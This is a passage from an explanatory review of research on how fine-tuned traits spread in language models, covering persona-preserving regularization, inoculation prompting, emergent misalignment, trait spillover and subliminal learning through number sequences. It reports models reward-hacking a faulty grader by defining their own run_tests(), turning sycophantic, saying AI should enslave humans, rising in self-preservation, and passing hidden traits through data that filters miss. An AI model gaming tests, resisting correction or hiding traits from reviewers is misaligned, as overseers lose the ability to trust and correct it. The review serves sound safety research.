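If the theory is right, changing the default persona first should make later training spread further. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training models in two stages, first with no system prompt and then with one of three system prompts. The table gives the rate of each behaviour under the second-stage prompt and, after the slash, the average rate under other prompts.

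| Training | Goblin mentions | Agreeing with wrong answers | Reward hacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage only | 40.2% / 46.4% | 60.5% / 52.3% | 74.2% / 64.5% |
| Second stage only | 63.8% / 0.4% | 67.1% / 46.1% | 78.0% / 27.0% |
| Both stages | 72.8% / 68.0% | 77.5% / 70.8% | 76.8% / 71.0% |

The researchers emphasise that the narrowness of the goblin habit fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Most of that drop is unsurprising, because the first stage had already spread goblins to every prompt. The change under other prompts during the second stage is more informative. When that stage started from an untrained model, goblins appeared in only 0.4% of answers under other prompts. The same training raised that share from 46.4% to 68.0% in a model that already had the habit. The increase for reward hacking was much smaller, from 64.5% to 71.0%.

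Earlier training on one behaviour could also make another behaviour spread more widely to other prompts. After goblin training, the narrowness of agreeing with wrong answers fell from 20.7 points to 7.4.

In a second test, Zhao and colleagues moved a prompt closer to the default. They took the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and trained the model to continue web texts under it as it would with no system prompt. The sentence's distance from the default fell from 0.0221 to 0.0014. Reward hacking trained under the sentence then spread completely, with narrowness falling from 18.5 points to about zero. But the narrowness of goblin mentions fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points, so something other than distance must have limited their spread to other prompts.

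The 61.9 figure also makes it harder to use the theory to explain what happened at OpenAI. In the experiment closest to the real case, which trained a model to mention goblins under a nerdy prompt, the habit mostly stayed under that prompt. OpenAI's training differed in many ways, including its use of rewards and the reuse of answers. The two-stage results suggest one way to reconcile the two findings. If the default persona already mentioned goblins a little, Nerdy training would have spread the habit more easily, and OpenAI does say that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

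### Preserving the default persona

If habits spread through the default persona, a developer can try to hold that persona still while training another. Zhao and colleagues call their method persona-preserving regularization. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\right].$$

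Here $f_0$ is the original model, $f_\theta$ is the model in training, $s_0$ is the default prompt and $x$ is a user's request. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when each possible answer has the same probability under both models, and it grows as they diverge. The penalty applies only to changes in how the model answers under the default prompt, so the model can still learn the habit under its training prompt. A simpler version mixes answers that the original model gave under the default prompt into the training data.

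The penalty worked well even with "You are a helpful assistant" as the training prompt. Qwen3-4B's goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. Reward hacking under other prompts fell from 69.5% to 10.7%. The result for Llama-3.1-8B was weaker, falling from 87.1% to 24.5%. The penalty also confined the harmful answers tied to the session number, cutting their rate under other prompts from 48.8% to 3.3%.

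The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader. The grader called a function named `run_tests()`, which the model could define itself so that it always passed. The table gives the average share of problems solved and the range of reward hacking over four test prompts. The ordinary penalty, which is common in reinforcement learning, discourages the model from changing under the training prompt rather than under the default one.

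| Training | Problems solved | Reward hacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| Rewards only | 44.0% | 41.8–54.7% |
| Rewards, ordinary penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| Rewards, inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 23.3–45.1% |
| Rewards, persona-preserving penalty | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

The difference in reward hacking is too large to be due to chance. The gain in problems solved is less certain, because it was measured on 150 test problems with three training runs per method.

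Unexpectedly, the hacking also disappeared under the training prompt, where the penalty doesn't apply. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples teach the habit directly, but in reinforcement learning the model has to find the exploit by chance before a reward can reinforce it. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the penalty made the model less likely to find it. This side effect is welcome when the habit is reward hacking, but with a personality like Nerdy, the penalty might also suppress the playful style that the developer wanted, which the researchers didn't test.

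Penalties of this kind can also block useful learning. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training models on examples that contained both a wanted and an unwanted trait. A similar penalty, applied on ordinary requests, performed worst of four existing methods across nine setups, even with the best of three strengths chosen for each setup. The researchers wanted only one of the traits to spread, but a penalty on all change discourages both. It suits a developer who wants everything about a persona to appear only with its prompt.

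### Naming the unwanted trait during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes it when the model is in use. In one test in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English but still often used capitals.

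The proposed explanation is that training changes a model most on examples to which it assigns low probability. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on an answer is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that answer. Suppose a model assigns a Spanish answer a probability of 0.001 by default and 0.95 when the prompt asks for Spanish. The loss is 6.9 without the request and 0.05 with it, so when the prompt asks for Spanish, the model has little left to learn about speaking it.

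Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found support for this in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*. Prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally prevented it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, no prompt made the model hack its tests before training, but some still prevented it afterwards, so lack of surprise can't explain everything.

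Part of the effect may come from using any fixed prompt in training. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with even an arbitrary prompt can tie a trait to that prompt, and that this can also suppress traits the developer wants to keep. Varying the prompt's wording reduced the problem. But a fixed prompt alone often isn't enough. Irrelevant instructions performed much worse than relevant ones in Wichers and colleagues' tests, and the session number did little to confine harmful answers.

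The method also requires the developer to know about the trait. OpenAI's prompt asked for playfulness, which might have helped confine playfulness to that prompt, but it didn't ask for references to goblins because nobody knew the model would pick up that habit. The prompt's wording also matters. In one of Wichers and colleagues' tests, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective.

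A trait that seems to be gone can return under certain prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the training data included 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in the same format as those examples. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the persona almost never appeared without a system prompt but appeared nearly every time under the inoculation prompt. It also returned at substantial rates under "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", though the rates varied widely between models. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under prompts very close to the original.

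Zhao and colleagues' table shows poor results for inoculation, but those results come from one small model and one prompt. Riché and colleagues cite a study of commercial-scale reinforcement learning in which inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. That study measured the broader harm that followed from reward hacking, so the two results don't contradict each other.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) refines inoculation to reduce the trait's return under unrelated prompts. The researchers set aside examples without the unwanted trait, 5% of the data, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. These clean examples had varied ordinary prompts, and the rest had the inoculation prompt. In all six setups, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the unwanted trait leaked less than with standard inoculation. The models also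 kept more of the wanted trait on average.

The clean examples must not contain the unwanted trait. Leakage rose substantially when the researchers let examples with the trait slip in among them, while inoculating some clean examples by mistake made little difference. A developer can find mentions of goblins with a keyword search, though it may also exclude a few legitimate mentions of frogs. A trait without telltale words would be harder to exclude.

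## How training one trait changes behaviour on other subjects

A model that mentions goblins under the wrong prompt is still showing the habit it learned from OpenAI's reward. Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers on subjects outside the training data, as well as traits that nobody meant to train.

### Emergent misalignment

In the first well-known case, reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. On a set of eight such questions, 20% of its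 answers were harmful, compared with none from the original model.

The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when they trained the model on secure code, or when they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for the flaws, for example for educational purposes. Flawed code therefore can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suspect that the intent behind the answers matters, since hiding a flaw from someone who asked for help implies malice, but supplying one on request doesn't. Inoculation prompting makes the same kind of change to the training prompts.

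How common the effect is depends on the model. It reached about 50% in GPT-4.1 but was nearly absent in weaker models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models they tested showed it consistently across training runs with different random seeds. They conclude that developers can often avoid it by stopping training early. Betley and colleagues doubt this, because the Qwen model they tracked was still improving at the coding task after its harmful tendencies had begun to grow. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data.

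How a tester asks the questions also affects the results. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers formatted as Python code, harmful answers became more frequent in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) similarly reports that the further a prompt's activations were from those of the training data before fine-tuning, the less harmful the answer tended to be afterwards. A few ordinary questions can therefore miss a change that is clear on prompts resembling the training data.

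### A straight line between two subjects

If a trait trained on one subject spreads to others in a regular pattern, a developer could estimate the spread without testing every subject. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, 2026) looked for such a pattern in two traits, giving unsafe advice and agreeing too readily with the user (sycophancy). They trained models on unsafe answers about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on that subject and on others, such as cooking and home repairs. For sycophancy, they trained on legal or medical questions. They used five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two from the Qwen family and one each from Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba. They varied the learning rate and other settings to produce many versions of each model, ranging from barely changed to thoroughly retrained.

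The two rates don't rise in proportion, but they roughly follow a straight line after a probit transform. For a rate $p$, the transform gives the point $z$ on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the area to its left, written $z = \Phi^{-1}(p)$. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. This stretches the two ends of the scale, where a rate has little room left to move. The relationship is

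$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

In an invented example, the intercept $\alpha$ is −0.5 and the slope $\beta$ is 0.6. If a model gives unsafe advice on 50% of questions in the trained subject, $z$ is 0 there and −0.5 in the other subject, which converts back to a rate of about 31%. If the rate in the trained subject is 90%, $z$ is 1.28 there and $0.6 \times 1.28 - 0.5 = 0.27$ in the other subject, which converts to about 61%, so a 40-point increase in the trained subject raises the rate in the other by about 30 points.

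For each pair of subjects, the results from all five models fell close to a single line. In the 14 pairs reported in the main analysis, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation. Common ways of restraining training, such as weight decay or updating fewer parameters, hardly changed the slope. They mostly reduced the trait's spread to other subjects by making the model learn less in the trained subject.

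A fit of 90% is easier to reach when learning rates differ by a factor of up to a million, as they did here. When models range from untouched to fully retrained, any two rates that rise together will fit a line fairly well. Predicting results for a model left out when fitting the line is a harder test. The median score on this test was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing that model's average. Seven of the 50 tests for unsafe advice scored below zero. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits, so the scores probably differ partly because the unsafe advice rates varied less. With an error of that size, a developer can still distinguish a model at 60% from one at 20%, but can't establish that a rate is near zero.

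The line also depends on the judge's grading instructions. Mukherjee and colleagues' instructions marked 25.4% of about half a million answers about medicine and home repairs as unsafe, while those from the original work on emergent misalignment marked 4.3% of the same answers. The straight-line pattern held under both, but the rates aren't comparable. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested 8 models and 13 training sets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways, so averaging the behaviours into one rate hides these differences.

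### Training only the later layers

The slope did depend on which layers the training could change. Unsafe advice spread less when Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the last three layers than when they updated only the first three. For medical training and advice on home repairs, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. For all ten pairs of subjects in the larger Qwen model, training the last layers also gave a lower slope than training the whole model.

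A lower slope doesn't guarantee less spread, because the intercept can also differ. The researchers therefore matched runs with nearly the same unsafe rate in the trained subject. Across all matched comparisons, training the last layers lowered the unsafe rate in other subjects by a median of only 2 percentage points, since many of the runs had learned little. When both models gave unsafe advice at least half the time in the trained subject, the median reduction was 28 points. Many of these comparisons reuse the same training runs, so they aren't independent, but the reduction is large enough to take seriously.

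Sycophancy was about as common in the other subjects as in the trained one, whichever layers the researchers trained. They suggest that it generalises more easily. The form of the questions may also contribute. In both training examples printed in the paper, one legal and one medical, the user gives a name and then states a mistaken belief. If the questions on the other subjects also have this form, a model could detect this pattern whatever the subject.

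Training only the later layers probably also limits how far useful skills spread. When the researchers trained the larger Qwen model on ordinary reading comprehension, improvements carried over less to new kinds of text if only those layers had changed. A developer therefore can't use this method alone to make a skill spread while keeping a persona from spreading.

### Spillover from one trait to another

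In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured spillover among 24 traits, including cooperation, sycophancy, power-seeking and risk-seeking. They strengthened one trait at a time and scored the model on all 24, which gives a matrix with a row for each strengthened trait and a column for each measured trait.

They had four ways of strengthening a trait: a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward. The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, though not every method was used on every model. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

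$$S(A \to B) = z_B(\text{model after strengthening } A) - z_B(\text{original model}),$$

where $z_B$ is the average judge's score for B, converted to log-odds and divided by its standard deviation. A spillover of 1 is therefore a shift of one standard deviation.

In a typical run, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the target trait (a median ratio of 0.27). If training raised the target by 2, the others would move by roughly 0.5 on average, some up and some down. Because this average ignores the direction of each change, random variation would make it greater than zero even if the traits were unrelated.

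The effects of a system prompt predicted those of supervised fine-tuning for the same trait with a rank correlation of 0.58, so a prompt can serve as a preliminary check that requires no training. The effects of fine-tuning the other two models were better predictors, at 0.71. Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the tests but not the results, reached only about 0.35. Reinforcement learning produced a rather different pattern of effects, which had a correlation of 0.42 with those of supervised fine-tuning. Hunter and colleagues take this as a limit on the Persona Selection Model, because selecting the same character should have similar side effects whichever method is used.

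Training some harmless-looking traits into the models also strengthened worrying ones in all three. Fine-tuning a model to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10. Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, and it made the models less agreeable. The rise in compliance isn't so surprising in a model trained to cooperate, but few people would have predicted the rise in punitiveness.

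Spillover also often runs in only one direction. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged. A developer therefore can't identify the harmless traits that raise a dangerous one by training the dangerous trait and checking which others change.

### Drift

Part of the spillover has little to do with the trait that the researchers chose. Some traits moved in the same direction in run after run, and Hunter and colleagues call this drift. They estimate it for trait B by averaging the spillover onto B from all the other traits they trained:

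$$\hat{S}(A \to B) = \operatorname{mean}_{A' \neq A,B}\; S(A' \to B).$$

This estimate ignores the effect of A, yet it predicted the spillover from fine-tuning as well as the system prompts did, with a correlation of 0.58. The system prompts' correlation is therefore not clear evidence of a link between particular pairs of traits, though the prompts may still predict something beyond drift.

Qwen3.5-9B drifted towards claiming sentience, showing less concern for the user and refusing fewer harmful requests. Across the 24 traits, its drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the model and its base version. Fine-tuning on almost anything may therefore undo part of the training that made the model an assistant.

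The worrying links between traits may be weaker than they appear. When the researchers trained other traits in Qwen3.5-9B, compliance with harmful requests rose by an average of 0.56, so much of the 0.84 rise from training cooperation may be general drift from fine-tuning. The right baseline is a model fine-tuned on similar data that targets no particular trait. Hunter and colleagues trained three such copies of each model, and in the Qwen3.5-9B copies, traits shifted about half as much as they typically did when the researchers trained a different trait.

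They ran every other combination of trait, method and model only once, so they can't tell how much a result would change if they repeated the training. Schreiber and Goldstein's experience with random seeds suggests it could change a lot. The strongest links are probably overstated, because they are the largest of several hundred. Agreement between three models reduces this problem, but two of the three are versions of the same model. The broad pattern of drift is much more reliable, because it is averaged over many runs.

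### Warmth and accuracy

The choice of baseline is also central to a dispute about warm personas. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer tone without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

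The warm models' error rates were 4.9 to 8.6 percentage points higher than the originals' on all four tests. The gap depended on what else the user wrote.

| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models |
| --- | --- |
| Question only | 7.4 points |
| Question, with admiration or deference | 5.2 points |
| Question, with sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question, with a false belief | 11.0 points |
| Question, with a false belief and emotion | 12.1 points |

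The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. The effect on sycophancy is also smaller than the 11 points may suggest, because warm models already made about 7 more errors per hundred questions when the user stated no belief. The false belief added only about 4 more.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning alone could explain the warm models' errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on one of them. Using a system prompt to make models warmer had effects similar to those of warm fine-tuning, but weaker and less consistent.

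However, the directness of a cold style might itself improve accuracy and hide damage from the training, so it isn't a neutral baseline. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing control by training models on conversations from the same source without rewriting them. The three models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, lost about as much accuracy from these plain conversations as from the warm ones, and sometimes more. DeepSeek's mathematics score, for example, fell from 0.82 to 0.55 with plain answers and to 0.59 with warm ones. The researchers attribute the losses to the mismatch between casual conversations and test questions.

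This objection is serious but not decisive. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, which could do more general damage, and they tested medicine and misconceptions with multiple-choice questions. Ibrahim and colleagues had the models write free-form answers, which leave more room for a warm tone to soften a correction. Small models may also lose accuracy from almost any fine-tuning, while larger ones lose it mainly from warmth. The cold control covered only the larger models, so both results could be right.

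Some of Shi and colleagues' own results suggest that training for warmth can do harm. They also trained the models on questions that closely matched their tests, with answers that were either always warm or in a tone suited to the subject. All three models scored lower on a test of honesty under pressure when trained on the always-warm answers, by 7 to 29 percentage points. But the suited tones included firm answers to users who were wrong, so the gap may be due as much to firmness raising one score as to warmth lowering the other. The most useful next experiment would be to train the larger models on the unrewritten conversations and test them with open questions.

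### Character as a hidden variable

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that fine-tuning can change unrelated behaviours together by changing a stable disposition that affects answers on every subject. They call this disposition a latent variable because researchers can observe only its effects. This resembles the idea that a model infers a whole character from a few details in a prompt, except that here the model learns the character in training.

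In one experiment, researchers trained two models on the same questions about health, careers and car maintenance, paired with either incorrect advice or answers from GPT-5 playing an openly evil assistant. Training on the evil answers made the models give malicious answers to other questions and left their general knowledge almost intact. Training on the incorrect advice produced almost no malicious answers but lowered scores on a broad knowledge test.

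The comparison is biased towards the character explanation, because the evil answers openly expressed the malice that the judge was looking for, while the incorrect ones were only wrong. Bad advice can also have larger effects. Betley and colleagues cite research in which training on harmful medical, financial and sports advice led to misalignment rates of up to 40%. The test with requested security flaws is better evidence for Su and colleagues' view, because the training answers stayed the same and only their apparent motive changed. Su and colleagues also found that sycophancy and confident fabrication carried over to new subjects more strongly than evil did, which fits how easily sycophancy spread in the probit experiments.

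### Behavioural couplings

A model could learn from its training text that two traits belong together. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this by inventing characters with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on 1,000 documents about such a character, mixed with ordinary web text. Training on these documents alone produced neither habit in the models.

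The researchers then fine-tuned the models on question-and-answer examples of just one habit. A model that had learned to explain science like a duck began urging users to let their friendships go. Across three characters and two models, the second habit appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to bring it out. It never appeared in models that had the same fine-tuning without the documents. When they trained Qwen on a similar habit instead, such as an interest in chemistry rather than quantum mechanics, the character's second habit appeared in at most 10% of answers.

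Couplings can also form a chain. The researchers added documents about another character that discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After training on duck-style science, the model recommended whisky in 64% of its answers to the relevant questions, even though no document mentioned both ducks and whisky.

A system prompt can also activate a coupling. When the researchers merely told the Qwen model to show the first habit, the second appeared in 45% to 56% of answers, compared with none in a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. Linnea's biography may have activated a similar coupling in Opus.

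Hahm and colleagues could prevent the second habit by training the model against it beforehand, but this works only if the developer already knows about the coupling. The experiment also made couplings unusually easy to learn. The instructions for writing the documents presented the two habits as established traits of one character. For a character that loves owls and acacia trees, they specified that anyone who prefers another animal doesn't prefer acacias. Some of the selectivity the researchers found may therefore come from the documents. Ordinary text rarely links two traits so strongly, so couplings learned from it are probably weaker.

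## How a trait passes through data that never mentions it

The models that began discouraging friendships had been trained on documents about a character who did the same. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can also pick up a teacher model's trait from data that doesn't mention it, such as lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning.

### Owls in number sequences

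The main experiment used two copies of the same version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers told one copy, the teacher, in a system prompt that it loved owls. They then asked it to write number sequences, such as "285, 574, 384", and discarded every answer that didn't fit a strict format, so only numbers remained. They fine-tuned the other copy, the student, on these sequences and asked it for its favourite animal in many wordings.

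The two controls were the original model and a student fine-tuned on numbers that the same model had written without the owl prompt. The second is the better baseline because training on numbers can itself change which animals a model names. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree in over 60% of answers, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

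A rate of 12% is high for any one animal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) points out that Cloud and colleagues chose animals by testing which ones the model already tended to prefer, so the result doesn't show that an unusual preference would transfer as easily. A favourite animal is also a much simpler trait than a whole persona.

The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning for maths problems, which developers are much more likely to use as training data than random numbers. In one test, the teacher gave harmful answers after fine-tuning on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and contained nothing harmful. Students trained on this reasoning still gave some harmful answers to unrelated questions, while students of harmless teachers didn't. Harmfulness also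 passed through number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The researchers then looked for the trait in the filtered data. Language models prompted to detect it couldn't do so reliably, even when given examples to learn from. The researchers also read many of the sequences themselves and found no sign of it.

### Why shared starting weights matter

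Researchers already knew that a student model could learn more from a teacher model than the training examples seem to contain. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network to match a larger one's probabilities for images of handwritten digits, leaving out every image of a 3. After they corrected the student's tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The student could learn about 3s from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits, since some 2s look more like a 3 than others do.

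Number sequences have no such resemblance to owls, so Cloud and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the weights. A simplified version of their argument starts with a teacher and a student that have identical weights. Training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. For a given input, let the matrix $J$ describe how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

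$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying this change by the teacher's change gives

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input. The weights that make the teacher favour owls also slightly affect which numbers it writes. When a student with the same starting weights learns to write those numbers, it adjusts some of the same weights in the same direction, and its answers about animals change too. In a student with different starting weights, the weights that affect the numbers may not affect its preference for owls, so the argument no longer applies.

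The theorem explains how transfer can happen but doesn't predict how large it will be. It covers a single small training step, while a real student is trained for many steps and only on the numbers that passed the filter. Moving towards the teacher overall doesn't guarantee that the student acquires any particular trait. In the owl experiment, the teacher differed from the student only in its prompt, not in its weights, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover that case.

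A test on handwritten digits supports the general idea. Cloud and colleagues trained a student model on images that weren't handwritten digits, and had it match only the teacher's outputs that didn't stand for any digit. The student still learned to classify handwritten digits.

Tests with different models were consistent with the theorem. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed the preferences of a GPT-4.1 nano student but not those of a student based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained a hint about owls that any model could understand, the Qwen student should have learned it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, however, passed preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*, says that the effect requires the same or "behaviourally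 matched" base models.

### Weak transfer between different models

That condition turned out to be too strict. Tang and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of small open models whose versions differ in their starting weights or the order of their training data. Some released versions that were supposed to have different starting weights actually shared them, so the researchers trained new ones. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' numbers, and counted how many students gave that animal a higher probability than every control student did.

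| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance can't explain the lower rows. When both properties differed, 5,010 students beat every control, and chance would rarely have produced more than 586. But the typical increase was tiny, and the median would be even smaller if it included the students that didn't beat the controls. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting text in general. Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, but they make it much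 stronger in Pythia. The difference was smaller in the OLMo family, where the median was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 for models with different starting weights and training text.

Tang and colleagues also tested which feature of the numbers transmits the preference. They replaced every number with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher used each number at the start of a sequence. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers, yet students of the same model kept 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, though only 5% to 36% in OLMo. The effect also fell sharply when Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers in GPT-4.1 nano's data. The signal can therefore be as simple as certain numbers appearing slightly more often, but in some models it depends more on their order.

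An invented example shows why a reader would miss such a preference. Suppose 087 normally makes up 1% of the numbers a model writes, and the owl prompt raises this to 1.2%. A reader could not see the difference in a sequence of ten numbers. In 10,000 such sequences, 087 would appear about 1,200 times instead of 1,000, which is more than six standard deviations above the normal count.

### The LoRA objection

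Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from a particular method of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights in a model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are long and thin, the rank $r$ is their narrow dimension, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

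The researchers repeated the number experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with ranks from 1 to 512 and with full fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the teacher's favourite animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
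| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |

The preferences that transferred did so best at a middle rank, which differed between animals. Transfer disappeared with full fine-tuning. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank, and Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no transfer for any animal tested. Cloud and colleagues had used only rank 8 for their open models, which helps explain why they found the effect for just four animals in those models.

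Some of the rates are well below the model's rate before training, as with cats at rank 128. Training on numbers probably makes the model name some animals less often, whatever the teacher prefers. Nief and colleagues compared their students with the model before training, not with students trained on neutral numbers, so they may have missed some weak transfer.

Transfer also depended on the system prompt. A student trained under Qwen's default prompt named wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt but 12.9% with an empty one. A student trained under a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT named wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt but 0.9% under Qwen's. But with owls, the ChatGPT prompt produced no transfer even when it was used in both training and testing.

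Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to the word "Qwen" in the default prompt. Applying the LoRA correction only at that word restored most of the preference, and turning it off only there removed most of it. When students trained with an empty system prompt, the effect was concentrated at the tokens that mark conversation turns. In the Persona Hierarchy experiments, goblin habits that spread widely also depended on such tokens.

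### What the objection means for ordinary training

Even if the effect is a LoRA artefact, it still matters because many developers use LoRA. LoRA needs far less memory than full fine-tuning, and one server can run many corrections on top of the same model. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* also found that it learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets. A developer who trains and deploys a model with the same default prompt also meets the condition that the prompts match. However, transfer varied so much with the rank, the animal and the particular set of numbers that a single training run could easily show none.

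Later evidence contradicts the strongest form of the claim. Tang and colleagues fully fine-tuned Pythia with plain gradient descent and found transfer, though it was weaker than with LoRA and the training made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. They found no transfer with AdamW, a more common training algorithm, at any of eight learning rates. They also cite Lawrence Feng's finding that full fine-tuning transfers a preference when the student trains on far more than 10,000 examples.

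The evidence points to no effect for full fine-tuning with AdamW on about 10,000 examples. This may not hold for companies that train on much more data. It's also unclear whether it applies to Cloud and colleagues' most consistent results, which came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because OpenAI doesn't disclose which method the service uses.

### Yes-or-no answers to nonsense questions

A persona can also affect later answers through unrelated text without any training. The idea grew out of work on lie detection. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked models a fixed set of yes-or-no questions after a statement that might be a lie. A simple classifier could detect from the answers whether the model had just lied, even when the questions were ambiguous or meaningless, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?"

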